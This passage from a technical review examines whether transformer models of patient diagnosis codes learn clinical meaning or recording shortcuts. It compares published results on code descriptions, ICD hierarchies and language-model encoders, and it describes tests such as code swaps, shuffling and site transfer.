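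The study also tested whether the model uses its internal features to link a drug to its effect. Warfarin, a blood thinner, raises the INR, a measure of how slowly blood clots, and FlatASCEND reproduces some of this effect when it generates patient histories. If the model uses its features for a high INR to do this, switching them off should weaken the effect. In three of four experiments, changing these features had a larger effect than changing the same number of random ones did on average, but in one of those three the warfarin effect grew stronger. All the results fell within the range that random features produced. FlatASCEND has features for warfarin and for a high INR, but the experiments did not establish that it uses them to connect the drug with its effect.

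## What changes when the meaning of codes is added or removed?

Researchers can also give a model the meaning of its codes and measure how much its predictions improve. For example, I21 is the code for acute myocardial infarction, and I22 is the code for a second infarction within 28 days. Adding the information that these are nearly the same condition should improve a transformer's predictions only slightly if it has already learned this from patient records, and more if it hasn't.

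A large gain from adding the meaning of codes would suggest that the code-only model lacked useful information. A gain near zero is harder to interpret, because the model may have already learned the meaning or the task may not require it. For example, a model that ranks patients by how often they visit a clinic would gain nothing from the names of their diseases.

### Writing records out in words

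Gupta and colleagues ran the most direct version of this experiment, using a method they call tEHR. They replaced each code in records from MIMIC-IV, the Boston database, with its official description, and wrote out measured values and the time since the previous event. They then gave the resulting text to Mistral-7B, a language model with about 7 billion parameters.

Mistral was first trained to predict the next piece of text in unlabelled records, and then to predict one outcome at a time. Its original weights stayed fixed, and training adjusted only small matrices added to them. The four outcomes were death in intensive care (7.7% of test cases), return to intensive care (14.3%), death in hospital (2.8%) and readmission to hospital within 30 days (21.2%). The model made its death predictions at admission and its return and readmission predictions at discharge, using only events recorded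 by then.

For comparison, Gupta and colleagues trained the same Mistral on atomic codes, where each code is a single new token with a new embedding. As the relabelling argument implies, this version gets no information from a code's name. They also trained a smaller transformer on codes alone, without any language model, and an XGBoost model on code counts. In further tests, they altered tEHR's input text in several ways. The table gives AUROC.

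| Model or change | Death in intensive care | Return to intensive care | Death in hospital | Hospital readmission |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral with descriptions (tEHR) | 0.887 | 0.794 | 0.932 | 0.775 |
| Mistral with atomic codes | 0.772 | 0.703 | 0.871 | 0.766 |
| Code-only transformer | 0.866 | 0.773 | 0.911 | 0.765 |
| Code-only transformer, started from description embeddings | 0.843 | 0.778 | 0.897 | 0.766 |
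| XGBoost on code counts | 0.817 | 0.713 | 0.868 | 0.742 |
| tEHR with hashed names | 0.766 | 0.702 | 0.873 | 0.736 |
| tEHR with scrambled names | 0.791 | 0.705 | 0.869 | 0.728 |
| tEHR without measured values | 0.851 | 0.759 | 0.913 | 0.752 |
| tEHR without elapsed times | 0.887 | 0.794 | 0.931 | 0.772 |

Hashing replaces every name with a unique but meaningless identifier. Scrambling swaps names between events of the same kind within a patient's record, so the text still contains plausible medical language. Both changes reduced performance far more than removing the measured values did. Gupta and colleagues conclude that the language model's knowledge of medical terms improves its performance beyond what its size alone would explain.

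### How much of the drop comes from meaning?

Replacing descriptions with atomic codes lowered Mistral's AUROC for predicting deaths in intensive care from 0.887 to 0.772. But the code-only transformer reached 0.866 without descriptions, and XGBoost, which only counts codes, reached 0.817. The missing descriptions therefore cannot fully explain Mistral's low score with atomic codes.

tEHR scores 0.021 higher than the code-only transformer on three tasks and 0.010 higher on hospital readmission. These differences are much larger than the variation between training runs, but the two models also differ in size and design. Size matters, because a language model with 0.6 billion parameters scored only 0.822 for deaths in intensive care when it read the same descriptions. On that task, tEHR's advantage looks larger in AUPRC, where it scored 0.424 and the code-only transformer scored 0.370.

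Mistral's new code embeddings may have had too little training. The database has about 15,000 distinct codes, and each new embedding has to work with a network whose original weights were trained on ordinary text and stay fixed. The atomic-code version spent 5.45 GPU-hours on pretraining, compared with 85.11 for tEHR and 96.11 for the code-only transformer. Some of this difference is expected because a typical event takes up 7.4 tokens as text and only one as a code, so the hours alone don't prove that the embeddings were undertrained.

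The size of the drop on each task gives another clue. It was 0.115 and 0.091 for the two intensive care tasks, which had about 75,000 training examples each, 0.061 for deaths in hospital, with 279,000, and only 0.009 for hospital readmission, with 426,000. That is the pattern one would expect if the new embeddings needed more data, because they also learn during the second stage. The tasks differ in other ways too, so four of them cannot settle the matter. (For readmission, the drop in AUPRC was larger, from 0.556 to 0.511.)

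Hashing has a similar weakness. Mistral's tokenizer probably splits each meaningless identifier into several fragments, and the same fragments appear in the identifiers of unrelated codes. The model then has to learn which combinations of fragments stand for which condition, which a model with one token per code doesn't have to do.

Scrambling removes more than the meaning of names. Suppose a patient has a glucose of 180 and a creatinine of 1.2. After scrambling, the record might give a creatinine of 180 and a glucose of 1.2. The names change places differently in the record of a patient who has had different tests, so "creatinine" no longer stands for the same test in both records. This would harm a code-only model as well. Yet scrambling leaves some of the meaning in place if names only change places within a record, because a patient's list of diagnoses stays the same. Applying one fixed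 shuffle to the whole database would be more informative. A model that learns its codes from scratch would be unaffected, so any drop in tEHR's score would come from the names.

The comparison that changes the least is between the two code-only transformers, which have the same design and training but start with different embeddings, one with random vectors and the other with a language model's vectors for the code descriptions. Starting from descriptions raised AUROC by 0.005 and 0.001 on the two tasks about returning patients, and lowered it by 0.023 and 0.014 on the two about deaths. If the random-start model had lacked a lot of useful meaning, the descriptions should have helped more consistently. However, long training can overwrite the starting vectors of common codes, and an average over all patients can hide a benefit for rare codes.

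All these models also received medication, procedures and laboratory tests, so the results are only indirect evidence about classifiers that use diagnosis codes alone.

### Sharing information through the ICD tree

Some methods supply the relations between codes instead of their names. GRAM, a recurrent model from 2017 that Ma and colleagues included in their comparison, takes a weighted sum of the vectors of a code and its ancestors:

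gᵢ = Σⱼ αᵢⱼ eⱼ

The weights αᵢⱼ are positive, add up to 1 and are learned in training. For example, the vector for I21.0 (a heart attack through the heart's front wall) might be 20% its own, 50% that of I21 and 30% that of the block I20–I25. If I21.0 is rare, most of its vector then comes from parent codes, whose vectors are also trained on patients with related codes. This should help rare codes most, which fits GRAM's lead on the rarest diagnoses in that comparison.

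Thukral and colleagues brought the idea to transformers, using only diagnosis codes as input. Their version of BEHRT can add vectors for a code's first one or two characters as well as for its three-character category. Their second model starts from a graph that links two codes, a and b, if they appear together in hospital admissions more often than chance predicts:

PMI(a, b) = log [P(a, b) / (P(a)P(b))]

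If two codes each appear in 10% of admissions, they would appear together in 1% by chance. If they actually appear together in 2%, their PMI is log(2%/1%) = log 2, or about 0.69. Dividing by the rate expected by chance corrects for how common each code is, so I10 (high blood pressure) doesn't get a strong link to every other code. The graph also links each code to its chapter, block and two-character group. A small network then mixes each code's vector with those of its neighbours, and a transformer uses the results as its starting embeddings.

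The table compares AUROC with no hierarchy and with all three levels. For the last task, Thukral and colleagues froze the model trained on MIMIC-IV and trained only a new output layer on intensive care records from other hospitals.

| Task | BEHRT, no hierarchy | BEHRT, all levels | Graph, no hierarchy | Graph, all levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Readmission within 30 days | 0.681 | 0.692 | 0.699 | 0.711 |
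| Next admission is an emergency | 0.768 | 0.792 | 0.750 | 0.757 |
| Return to intensive care, other hospitals | 0.565 | 0.565 | 0.565 | 0.587 |

The gains within MIMIC-IV are small but consistent. Across all combinations of levels, 26 of 28 comparisons were statistically significant. Only the graph model also improved on data from other hospitals, where its AUROC stayed below 0.59.

Thukral and colleagues also report that the hierarchy made related codes more similar inside the graph model. The average cosine similarity between codes with the same first two characters rose from 0.286 to 0.357. But it rose slightly more, from 0.267 to 0.344, between codes from the same chapter that begin differently. So the hierarchy didn't make codes with the same first two characters more distinct from the rest of their chapter. Without figures for codes from different chapters, we can't rule out that all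 codes became more alike.

They expected rare codes to benefit most, but they did not break the results down by frequency.

### Holding rare codes near their starting point

Elhussein, Meddeb and colleagues (2025), in *KEEP*, combined a medical hierarchy with patterns in patient records. They first applied node2vec, which takes random walks through the hierarchy and gives similar vectors to conditions that appear close together on those walks. They then continued training on patient records with GloVe, the co-occurrence method, but added a penalty:

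GloVe error + λ Σᵢ |wᵢ − wᵢ⁰|²

Here wᵢ is the current vector of condition i, wᵢ⁰ is its starting vector from the hierarchy, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. A common condition occurs with many others, so the GloVe error has many terms that can pull its vector away from wᵢ⁰. A rare condition has few such terms, so its vector stays close to wᵢ⁰.

Elhussein and colleagues tested the vectors in a one-layer transformer that takes up to 20 diagnoses per patient as input. The readmission task uses MIMIC-IV data, and the other tasks use UK Biobank data. The table gives AUPRC.

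| Outcome | Prevalence | GloVe (records only) | node2vec (hierarchy only) | KEEP (both) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any diabetes complication | 17.2% | 0.54 | 0.60 | 0.61 |
| Peripheral vascular disease in diabetes | 1.7% | 0.13 | 0.20 | 0.28 |
| Kidney disease in diabetes | 2.8% | 0.32 | 0.34 | 0.36 |
| Eye disease in diabetes | 9.7% | 0.46 | 0.46 | 0.48 |
| Neuropathy in diabetes | 3.4% | 0.27 | 0.31 | 0.32 |
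| Heart attack in angina | 9.6% | 0.22 | 0.22 | 0.22 |
| Acute renal failure in chronic kidney disease | 7.0% | 0.36 | 0.34 | 0.35 |
| Readmission within 30 days | 3.0% | 0.113 | 0.103 | 0.122 |

Combining the two sources usually helped, and it helped most with the rarest outcome, peripheral vascular disease. This doesn't show that rare input codes gained most, because patients who go on to develop the disease may have mostly common codes in their records. The study also didn't include a model that learned its embeddings from random starting values, as BEHRT did. GloVe is the nearest substitute because it uses records alone.

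GloVe learned a good deal without the hierarchy. In a separate test, it identified 82% of the conditions known to be related to type 1 diabetes, compared with 27% for node2vec and 93% for KEEP. For schizophrenia, GloVe identified more than KEEP (86% against 69%). The lists of related conditions included complications and other illnesses that patients often have at the same time, which co-occurrence is well suited to finding.

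### When words help without medical knowledge

A gain from replacing codes with their text descriptions need not come from medical knowledge. Hur and colleagues tested their text encoder, DescEmb, on laboratory tests, drugs and infusions from the first 12 hours of intensive care, without diagnoses. When predicting deaths in MIMIC-III, a model with one vector per code had an AUPRC of 0.313. A version of DescEmb that read the descriptions with a pretrained BERT reached 0.378, and a version that used a small recurrent network trained on no other text reached 0.400.

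The untrained encoder could use only the words that descriptions share, not their meaning. But it also read measured values digit by digit as part of the text, whereas the code model handled them in a separate small network. When Hur and colleagues gave the text encoders that same network, much of the advantage disappeared. The recurrent version then scored 0.344 for deaths in MIMIC-III. In the second database, eICU, it scored 0.237, compared with 0.240 for plain codes. An advantage remained on some tasks, including readmission in eICU.

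DescEmb was more useful when a model moved to another hospital. It outperformed plain codes on every task except readmission when the new hospital supplied little or no training data. It could process the new hospital's descriptions immediately. Hur and colleagues did not report results by code frequency, and they had removed codes that occurred fewer than five times.

MedTok, the method in *Multimodal Medical Code Tokenizer*, uses both descriptions and relations. One network encodes a code's description, and another encodes its surroundings in PrimeKG, a database of links between diseases, drugs and other biomedical concepts. MedTok then maps these encodings to the nearest entries in its learned list of tokens. Two codes with related meanings can share entries, even if they come from different coding systems.

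MedTok replaced the usual one-token-per-code input in five existing models, including BEHRT and TransformEHR. Average AUPRC rose by 3.3 percentage points on MIMIC-III and 2.7 on MIMIC-IV. The abstract reports 4.1 and 4.8, which are the gains on drug recommendation, the task that improved most. That task benefits directly from a database that links drugs to diseases.

Gains can also differ widely between models. For deaths in MIMIC-IV, the average gain of 3.5 points comes mostly from ETHOS, whose AUPRC rose from 0.282 to 0.412. BEHRT's rose only from 0.028 to 0.032. The study does not break down its results by how common the codes are.

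### A language model that was never trained on the records

Hegselmann, von Arnim and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models are Powerful Electronic Health Record Encoders*, gave a general-purpose language model, Qwen3-Embedding-8B, a list of each patient's codes written out in words, with measured values where available. The model turned the list into one vector, and a logistic regression used that vector to predict the outcome. Unlike tEHR, the language model was not trained further on patient records.

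On the 15 tasks of the EHRSHOT benchmark, the language model and CLMBR, the pretrained code model from the earlier EHRSHOT comparisons, both had an average AUROC of 0.769. Boosted decision trees trained on counts scored 0.777, although these counts included each code's relatives in medical hierarchies. When Hegselmann and colleagues joined the vectors from the language model and CLMBR, the score rose to 0.788, so each seems to contain information the other lacks.

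The tie shows that knowledge from general text can make up for a lack of training on patient records, at least on this benchmark, but not that CLMBR had learned the same knowledge from codes. The comparison also kept CLMBR frozen, which probably put it at a disadvantage. In the tEHR study, fine-tuning CLMBR raised its AUROC for predicting deaths in intensive care from 0.793 to 0.861.

To save space, Hegselmann and colleagues kept only the most recent occurrence of each code. If a clinic's software copies I10 into every visit, the language model still receives it once. The model matched CLMBR without data on how often each code had been recorded, so a high score on these tasks doesn't require that information. The input still shows how many different codes a patient has, which also depends on the clinic's recording habits.

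The language model did better than CLMBR on UK Biobank, with an average AUROC of 0.751 against 0.736. Only 16% of the UK Biobank codes had a match in CLMBR's vocabulary. When Hegselmann and colleagues restricted the language model to those codes, its score fell to 0.743. So about half of its advantage came from codes that CLMBR had no token for.

The language model's benefit was clearest when few patients were labelled. On EHRSHOT, the count-based model did worse with very small training sets but often caught up once it had 64 or 128 examples of each class. Hegselmann and colleagues did not test rare codes separately.

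### Do rare codes gain most?

*EHRAdapt* has the most direct evidence on this point. It gives each type of clinical event a vector with two parts:

e = Pz + Ba

The vector z is fixed, and a biomedical language model produces it from the event's description. All events share the matrix P. The second part, Ba, is a correction for each event that the model learns from patient records. All events share B, but each has its own a.

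Suppose I21 is common and I22 is rare. Their descriptions are similar, so their z vectors are close together. Training on the many patients with I21 changes P, which moves the vectors for both codes in much the same way, even if hardly any patients have I22. The model has to learn the correction for I22 mainly from those few patients.

EHRAdapt learned to predict the next event in the records of about 4 million Californian patients, using language models whose own weights stayed fixed. Removing the descriptions made predictions worse at every event frequency, but they worsened more than ten times as much for rare events as for the most frequent ones. Removing the individual corrections made predictions worse overall but better for the rarest events, where the corrections had probably overfitted.

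Common events dominate the average over all events, so this pattern barely shows in it. That may also be why the code-only transformer in the tEHR study gained so little from starting with description embeddings. *GLoC-EHR* (2026) uses a similar two-part vector. During pretraining, it hides the part specific to each code about half the time and keeps the description, so the model cannot rely entirely on what it has learned about each code separately.

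EHRAdapt covers more than diagnoses, and predicting the next event is a different task from predicting death. A rare code can affect a mortality model's AUROC only through the few patients who have it, so two models could have nearly the same AUROC even if one treated hundreds of rare diseases as meaningless symbols.

### What this implies for code-only models

The small gains from adding descriptions to well-trained models suggest that code-only transformers can learn most of the information useful for these predictions from the records. For common codes, what they learn is probably a good substitute for the description. I10 and I21 each appear in so many histories that a model can learn which conditions accompany them and how often patients die afterwards. For rare codes and codes from an unfamiliar coding system, models learn little or nothing that could replace the description.

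A model that predicts as well as one given code descriptions may still not have learned clinical meaning. Learning which codes occur together (level 2) could be enough if the outcome depends on little else. The strong results of count-based models on EHRSHOT support this interpretation.

Adding descriptions doesn't prevent shortcuts either. The description "routine check-up" gives a code's meaning, but not the reason one clinic enters it for every visitor and another only for healthy ones. A language model can learn to associate those words with survival, just as a code-only transformer can with the code itself, and both would make errors if the clinics changed how they use the code.

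## Which tests tell clinical meaning from a shortcut?

When a clinic changes how it uses a code, predictions that depended on the old habit go wrong. Researchers can check for this dependence before that happens by editing the records of test patients, running the trained classifier again and comparing the predictions. The most useful edits come close to testing for level 4, where the model responds to the patient's condition. These edits change either the patient's recorded condition or the recording pattern and keep the other the same.

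Few studies have checked anything beyond scores on similar patients. Of the 84 studies that Hama and colleagues reviewed, only seven tested whether the model generalised. Four tested it in another place, three on a different group of patients and two in a later period, so some did more than one. Thirty-eight of the 84 offered some way of explaining predictions. Hama and colleagues rated 59 studies at high risk of bias, mostly because of how they analysed their data. Their search ended in May 2023, so practice may have improved since.

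### Swapping one code for another

The two cheapest tests replace a single code and leave the rest of the record alone. In one, the new code means nearly the same but is much rarer or much more common. If the model has learned what both codes mean, the predicted risk should barely move. In the other, the new code is about equally common but medically unrelated, and the risk should fall to roughly what it would be without the original code. (In the relabelling argument, the rows of the embedding table moved along with the labels. Here the table stays fixed, so the new code brings the vector that the model learned for it.)

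In this invented example, two models predict death within a year, both with an AUROC of 0.85. Of a hospital's 100,000 patients, 8,000 have the code I50.9 (heart failure, unspecified) and 400 have I50.0 (congestive heart failure). Suppose the choice between these codes depends on the ward's software and not on the patient. Another 8,000 patients have H61.2 (impacted ear wax). A researcher takes 1,000 test patients with I50.9 and edits their records in three ways. The table gives the average predicted risk.

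| Record | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Original, with I50.9 | 24% | 24% |
| I50.9 deleted | 10% | 14% |
| I50.9 replaced with I50.0 (equivalent, rare) | 23% | 15% |
| I50.9 replaced with H61.2 (unrelated, equally common) | 11% | 23% |

A simple measure is the share of the original code's effect that survives the swap:

(risk after swap − risk after deletion) / (original risk − risk after deletion)

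For Model A, the equivalent code keeps 13/14, or 93%, of the effect and the ear wax code keeps 7%. For Model B, the equivalent code keeps 10% and the ear wax code keeps 90%. Model A responds to heart failure, while Model B predicts a higher risk for any common code. Model B can still rank patients well, because sick people collect more codes, most of them common.

Model A's result is evidence for level 3, knowledge of medical relations, but only for this pair of codes. It would not be evidence of this if the software shortened codes to three characters, because both would then become I50. Model A might also have learned that both codes come from the cardiology ward. Testing an equivalent code that other wards use would help rule this out.

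A model may also fail on the equivalent code because 400 patients were too few for it to learn what I50.0 means. The ear wax swap distinguishes this gap from Model B's shortcut. A model with the gap would lower the risk after both swaps, whereas Model B lowers it only after the swap to the equivalent code. Some edits also produce histories unlike any in the training data, such as a long cardiology admission with ear wax as the only diagnosis. Averaging over several replacement codes from similar visits makes the result less dependent on one strange combination.

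Some datasets already contain equivalent codes from two coding systems. Placido, Yuan and colleagues (2023), in *A deep learning algorithm to predict risk of pancreatic cancer*, trained a transformer on the hospital diagnoses of 6.2 million people in Denmark, where hospitals used ICD-8 until 1994 and ICD-10 afterwards. They assumed that the model could combine information from both systems, so they did not map one to the other. Swapping codes for their counterparts in the other system would test that assumption, although the model would not have seen ICD-8 codes with recent dates.

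### What published edits have tested

*SurvAttack* (2024) resembles a swap test. It removes or replaces ICD-9 codes, guided by medical classifications, to find edits that change a model's predicted survival time. In one case, the prediction fell by 28%. Because the method searches for the most damaging edits, it shows that a model has weak points but not how the model responds to an ordinary swap. One of the paper's tables also mislabels code 427, which covers heart rhythm disorders, as heart failure, which is 428. A clinician should check any list of equivalent codes before a researcher relies on it.

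Other studies edit measurements. *Vital Trace* (2026) improves a patient's vital signs or laboratory results, for example by raising oxygen saturation to 95% when it is below 92%, and reports how often the predicted risk falls as expected. Researchers could write a similar list of edits for diagnosis codes. They should also report the size of each change, because this score counts a fall of 0.1 points the same as a fall of 10. Most models trained on real outcomes will also associate serious diagnoses with higher risk, so a change in the right direction is only weak evidence that a model has learned clinical meaning.

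Akagi, Seki and colleagues (2026), in *Generating Counterfactual Patient Timelines from Real-World Data*, trained a generative model on more than 300,000 patients. Simulated deaths in hospital became more common when patients were older or had higher creatinine or C-reactive protein, a marker of inflammation. Editing a laboratory value changes the result but not the fact that a doctor ordered the test. This is an advantage over editing a diagnosis code, which combines the finding with the decision to record it, so adding or deleting a code changes both. A classifier that reads only codes therefore also needs tests that change only the recording.

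### Deleting the codes that seem to matter

A researcher can test whether highly attended codes drive the predictions by blanking out the ten codes with the most attention and measuring how far the AUROC drops, then doing the same with ten other codes of similar frequency. If the drop is clearly larger for the highly attended codes, the model relied on them. The same test works for the most frequent codes, using less frequent codes that appear at similar places in patients' histories as the control.

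*A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (2018) explains that the drop is hard to interpret because deletion removes information and also creates inputs unlike those in the training data, and either can lower the score. The paper's solution is to delete the same inputs from the training data and retrain the model. In its image experiments, accuracy fell far less with retraining than without.

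However, retraining produces a new model, so it doesn't measure how much the original depended on the deleted codes. Suppose that deleting I50.9 lowers AUROC from 0.85 to 0.74, and that retraining without the code brings it back to 0.84. The new model probably gets similar information from other codes, such as J81 (fluid in the lungs) and I42 (disease of the heart muscle), but the original may still have depended heavily on I50.9. A small drop after retraining can therefore mean either that the deleted codes were uninformative or that other codes carry the same information.

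Neither version shows by itself whether a code matters for medical reasons. Choosing the codes based on medical knowledge helps. When Placido and colleagues trained their transformer on only 23 known risk factors for pancreatic cancer, its AUROC was 0.838, compared with 0.879 for about 2,000 codes. A model can thus rank patients almost as well using known risk factors alone. That doesn't show that the full model uses them in the same way, and the dates of the codes that were kept still reveal something about how often a patient went to hospital. Training on everything except the 23 risk factors would show how well a model can rank patients without them.

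### Shuffling the order

Shuffling a patient's diagnosis codes tests whether a model uses their order. Researchers should shuffle codes within visits separately from the visits themselves because, according to *Memorize and Rank* (2025), only the order of visits has a clinical rationale. Shuffling within visits cannot change BEHRT's predictions, but it can change Med-BERT's, because Med-BERT encodes billers' ranking of the codes. If Med-BERT's predictions changed, it would be using that ranking, which may depend on how serious a condition is or on the reimbursement for it.

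Aslam, Chapman and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Clinical Data Infrastructure and Comparative ML Evaluation for Hospitalisation Risk Prediction*, ran a shuffling test on British general-practice records. Their model was a temporal graph network, which represents events as points linked by the time between them, not a transformer. It predicted emergency admissions among people aged 65 and over from dated diagnoses and prescriptions. When they shuffled the events of 63,347 test patients 50 times without retraining the network, AUROC, AUPRC and calibration all got worse, so the network used the order of events.

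But even with the correct order, its AUROC was 0.702, compared with 0.733 for a logistic regression that used only demographics and the presence or absence of each code. A model can therefore depend on order without predicting better than one that ignores it.

Shuffling improved one measure, the share of true cases that the network identified. Aslam and colleagues suggest that this is because the network gives recent events more weight, while British doctors often code a chronic disease only once. Shuffling moves some of those old but important diagnoses closer to the present. If this explanation is right, the network had treated a recording habit as information about the disease.

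If shuffling the diagnosis codes lowers a model's performance, the model uses their order, but that order can reflect either the course of an illness or the way staff record it. A model whose performance doesn't drop works much like a bag-of-codes baseline, which ignores order but may still capture some clinical meaning.

### Taking out visit counts

Health records are repetitive. In the data behind *Context Clues* (2024), the average patient has 1,364 events but only 237 distinct ones, partly because record systems copy earlier entries forward. Keeping only the first occurrence of each code removes most of this repetition. If a model retrained on these shorter records scores just as well, the repeats weren't necessary for its performance, though it can still use the number of distinct codes.

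A more direct test is to give the invented patient with high blood pressure three extra follow-up visits that only repeat I10. If his predicted risk rises from 12% to 18%, the model is counting visits or codes and fails at level 4, even though patients with more visits may die more often. If the model reads only a limited number of tokens, the researcher should make sure the extra visits don't push out older diagnoses.

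It is also possible to compare only patients with equal numbers of visits:

P(sᵢ > sⱼ | i has the outcome, j does not, vᵢ = vⱼ)

Here s is the predicted risk, v is the number of visits, and ties again count as half. If a model's AUROC is 0.85 overall but only 0.60 in these pairs, much of its ranking accuracy came from differences correlated with the number of visits.

Those differences include real illness, so a drop doesn't prove that the model used a shortcut. In *Sequence models reveal diagnosis accumulation pathways beyond comorbidity burden* (2026), the number of hospital visits had a correlation of 0.454 with a score for patients' other diseases. A model trained on the diagnosis histories without outcome labels arranged patients mainly by a mixture of age, illness and hospital use.

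### Changing how much the model encodes

*Detecting Shortcut Learning for Fair Medical AI using Shortcut Testing* (Brown, Tomasev and colleagues, 2022) presents a test that changes the model instead of the records. The researchers trained networks to detect fluid around the lungs in chest X-rays and added a second output that predicts the patient's age. They rewarded or penalised good age predictions to different degrees, producing 125 networks whose internal vectors contain different amounts of information about age. They checked whether the networks that encoded age more strongly were also less fair, meaning their error rates differed more between ages.

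| Training data | Correlation between age-prediction error and unfairness |
|---|---|
| Original | −0.224 |
| Age gap between patients with and without fluid widened | −0.668 |
| Ages balanced between the two groups | 0.116 (not significant) |

The negative correlations mean that networks worse at predicting age tended to be fairer. This pattern is the sign of a shortcut, and it was strongest where the training data made age most useful for prediction. How well a network encoded age would have been a poor guide on its own, because among networks that predicted age about equally well, performance differed by 1.6% per decade of age after training on balanced data and by 47% after training on the data with the wider gap.

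The test can also rule out a suspected shortcut as the cause of a performance gap. A network for skin conditions encoded age and was much worse at recognising acne in older patients, but changing how strongly it encoded age had no significant effect on fairness.

All these experiments used images, but the procedure needs only internal vectors and a second output, so it would also work on a classifier of diagnosis codes. The second output could predict the clinic, the data source or the number of visits. The researcher would then check whether differences in performance between clinics grow as the model encodes the clinic more strongly. The correlations found in the image experiments don't apply to diagnosis codes. Age is harder to study in BEHRT, which receives it with every token, whereas the X-ray networks had to infer it from the image.

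An attribute such as the number of visits is partly a result of illness, so suppressing it may remove useful information. Brown and colleagues therefore count an attribute's influence as a shortcut only if it affects fairness without considerably improving performance. The test also requires researchers to suspect the right attribute. *Detecting Dataset Bias in Medical AI* (2025) examined ethnicity and type of insurance as possible shortcuts for predicting deaths in intensive care. Researchers working with diagnosis codes would also want to test attributes of the recording process, such as the software and the ward.

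### Predicting earlier

If a model relies on codes from an investigation already under way, its score should fall when the latest codes are missing. Placido and colleagues retrained their model without the diagnoses from the last 3, 6 or 12 months before the cancer diagnosis. The table gives the AUROC of the best model in each case for predicting cancer within three years.

| Diagnoses removed | AUROC |
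|---|---|
| None | 0.879 |
| Last 3 months | 0.843 |
| Last 6 months | 0.829 |
| Last 12 months | 0.827 |

Most of the loss comes from removing the last three months, and removing months 7 to 12 as well makes almost no further difference. Much of the ranking therefore doesn't depend on the final work-up. The attributions are consistent with this. Shortly before the diagnosis, jaundice, abdominal pain and weight loss contributed most, while type 2 diabetes, a known risk factor, became more important longer before it.

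The fall in AUROC is modest, but the change is much larger among the patients a screening programme would invite. Among the 1,000 people over 50 with the highest predicted risk in a population of a million, the model trained on all diagnoses would find about 320 who develop the cancer within a year. A model trained without the last three months of diagnoses would find about 70. Placido and colleagues treat the 70 as a conservative estimate of how many patients doctors would not already have been watching.

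This test needs a comparable cut-off date for patients without the disease, who have no date of diagnosis. Otherwise, the cut-off itself can reveal who became ill. Label leakage is also a risk, and *EHR2Trace* (2026) reports that explicit rules about when each entry became available exposed inflated scores.

The date of diagnosis may also be the wrong cutoff for predictions. Yang, Jiao and colleagues recommend predicting before the first observable sign that staff suspect a problem, such as a note or a test order, and repeating the analysis with other plausible signs. Diagnosis codes are usually among the latest signs. If a doctor orders a scan on Monday and the code appears on Thursday, a prediction on Tuesday comes before the code but after the doctor suspected a problem. Even a prediction on Sunday, before the order, may reflect a suspicion that nobody recorded.

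Predicting a diagnosis early doesn't show that a model learned clinical meaning if the label measures only who receives a code. *The Label Is Not the Disease* (2026) compared models trained on recorded diagnoses with models trained on blood and other tests taken when people joined UK Biobank. The models trained on diagnoses found about a quarter fewer unrecorded cases. For anaemia, the best model depended on whether the models were scored against later diagnoses or test results. Where measurements exist, researchers should use them to check whether a patient had the disease.

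### Holding out a code

A stricter version of the swap test uses a code that was absent from the model's training data. According to *EveryQuery* (2026), most pretrained models for health records work only on data with the same vocabulary as their training data, so their failure on a completely new code doesn't show whether they rely on shortcuts. The test is more useful for models that also receive code descriptions or the ICD tree.

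For a code-only model, researchers can hold a code out of fine-tuning. Suppose I50.0 (congestive heart failure) appears in the pretraining data, but researchers then fine-tune the model to predict death within a year using only patients without that code. They run the model on the excluded patients' records twice, once complete and once with I50.0 blanked out. If the average predicted risk is 22% with the code and 12% without it, the model has applied something it learned about I50.0 in pretraining to a new task. The comparison is needed because these patients' other heart diagnoses would raise their predicted risk anyway.

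A model could still pass by learning only which codes occur together (level 2). A failure is also ambiguous, because fine-tuning changes the rest of the network but not the vector for I50.0, so the network may no longer use that vector correctly.

### A later year or a new record system

In *EHR foundation models improve robustness in the presence of temporal distribution shift*, Guo, Steinberg and colleagues (2023) tested how well models perform on patients admitted years after the training data was collected. They trained CLMBR, the pretrained transformer, on records from Stanford's hospitals from 2009 to 2012, tested it on patients admitted up to 2021, and compared it with a logistic regression based on counts of codes. The table shows how much each model's AUROC fell. The row for long stays averages two later periods, and the other rows cover 2017 to 2021.

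| Outcome | CLMBR | Counts |
|---|---|---|
| Long hospital stay | 1.3% | 4.5% |
| Transfer to intensive care | 3.3% | 8.0% |
| Readmission within 30 days | 7.3% | 4.4% |

The transformer held up better on two tasks and worse on readmission, and calibration results were mixed. Guo, Steinberg and colleagues suggest that pretraining produces a representation of the patient that depends less on spurious patterns. The first two rows fit that idea, but a model's performance may also decline slowly because it relies on habits that change slowly. CLMBR also received each code's parents in the ICD tree, which could keep its input more stable when staff switch between subcategories.

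Any model's score may fall over time because the task has become harder. Training a new model on each later period shows what score is still achievable. Guo, Steinberg and colleagues did this for the count-based model.

A change of identifiers can reduce a model's performance far more than several years of ordinary drift. The Boston hospital behind MIMIC-III changed its record system in 2008, and the item number for heart rate changed from 211 to 220045 (*MIMIC-Extract*, 2019). *Feature Robustness in Non-stationary Health Records* (2019) trained models on older data and tested them on newer data. A random forest's AUROC for predicting death fell by 0.29, but by only 0.06 when experts had first grouped the items into clinical concepts.

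These were intensive care measurements, but the same thing can happen with diagnosis codes. A model may have correctly learned that a very fast heart rate is dangerous and still fail because heart rate is now recorded under an ID number that wasn't in its training data.

### Another hospital

When Placido and colleagues applied their Danish model to US veterans, changing only the codes to match, AUROC fell from 0.879 to 0.710. Only part of that 0.169 drop could be due to shortcuts in the Danish model, because a model trained from scratch on the veterans' data reached only 0.775, recovering 0.065. The remaining 0.104 is the gap between two models that were each trained on their own country's data, so patterns the Danish model learned cannot explain it. The veterans' dataset had far fewer cancer cases, which may account for some of that gap.

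Even the recoverable 0.065 has several possible causes. The median Danish patient had 22 diagnosis codes over 23 years, while the median veteran had 188 over 12 years. Placido and colleagues mention differences in billing, how often staff record diagnoses and when people seek care. The definition of a case also differed: in Denmark the diagnosis code was enough, but among veterans the cancer registry had to confirm it, because only 32.4% of veterans with the code were in the registry. In *Pancreatic cancer risk prediction using deep sequential modeling*, Zheng, Khan and colleagues (2025) later trained a transformer directly on veterans' records, with 19,426 cases, and found that adding medication improved its predictions.

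Lasko, Strobl and Stead (2023), in *Why Do Probabilistic Clinical Models Fail To Transport Between Sites?*, divide the causes of failure at a new site into two groups. The first group, which researchers can control, consists of overfitting, leaked information, mismatched definitions and using a model for a question it wasn't trained to answer. The second comes from how hospitals produce data, and includes local differences in what causes disease and in what staff choose to test and record. Only some of these causes involve shortcuts. A clinically sound model can still receive the wrong input if two hospitals choose different codes for equivalent laboratory tests, which can happen even when they use the same coding system.

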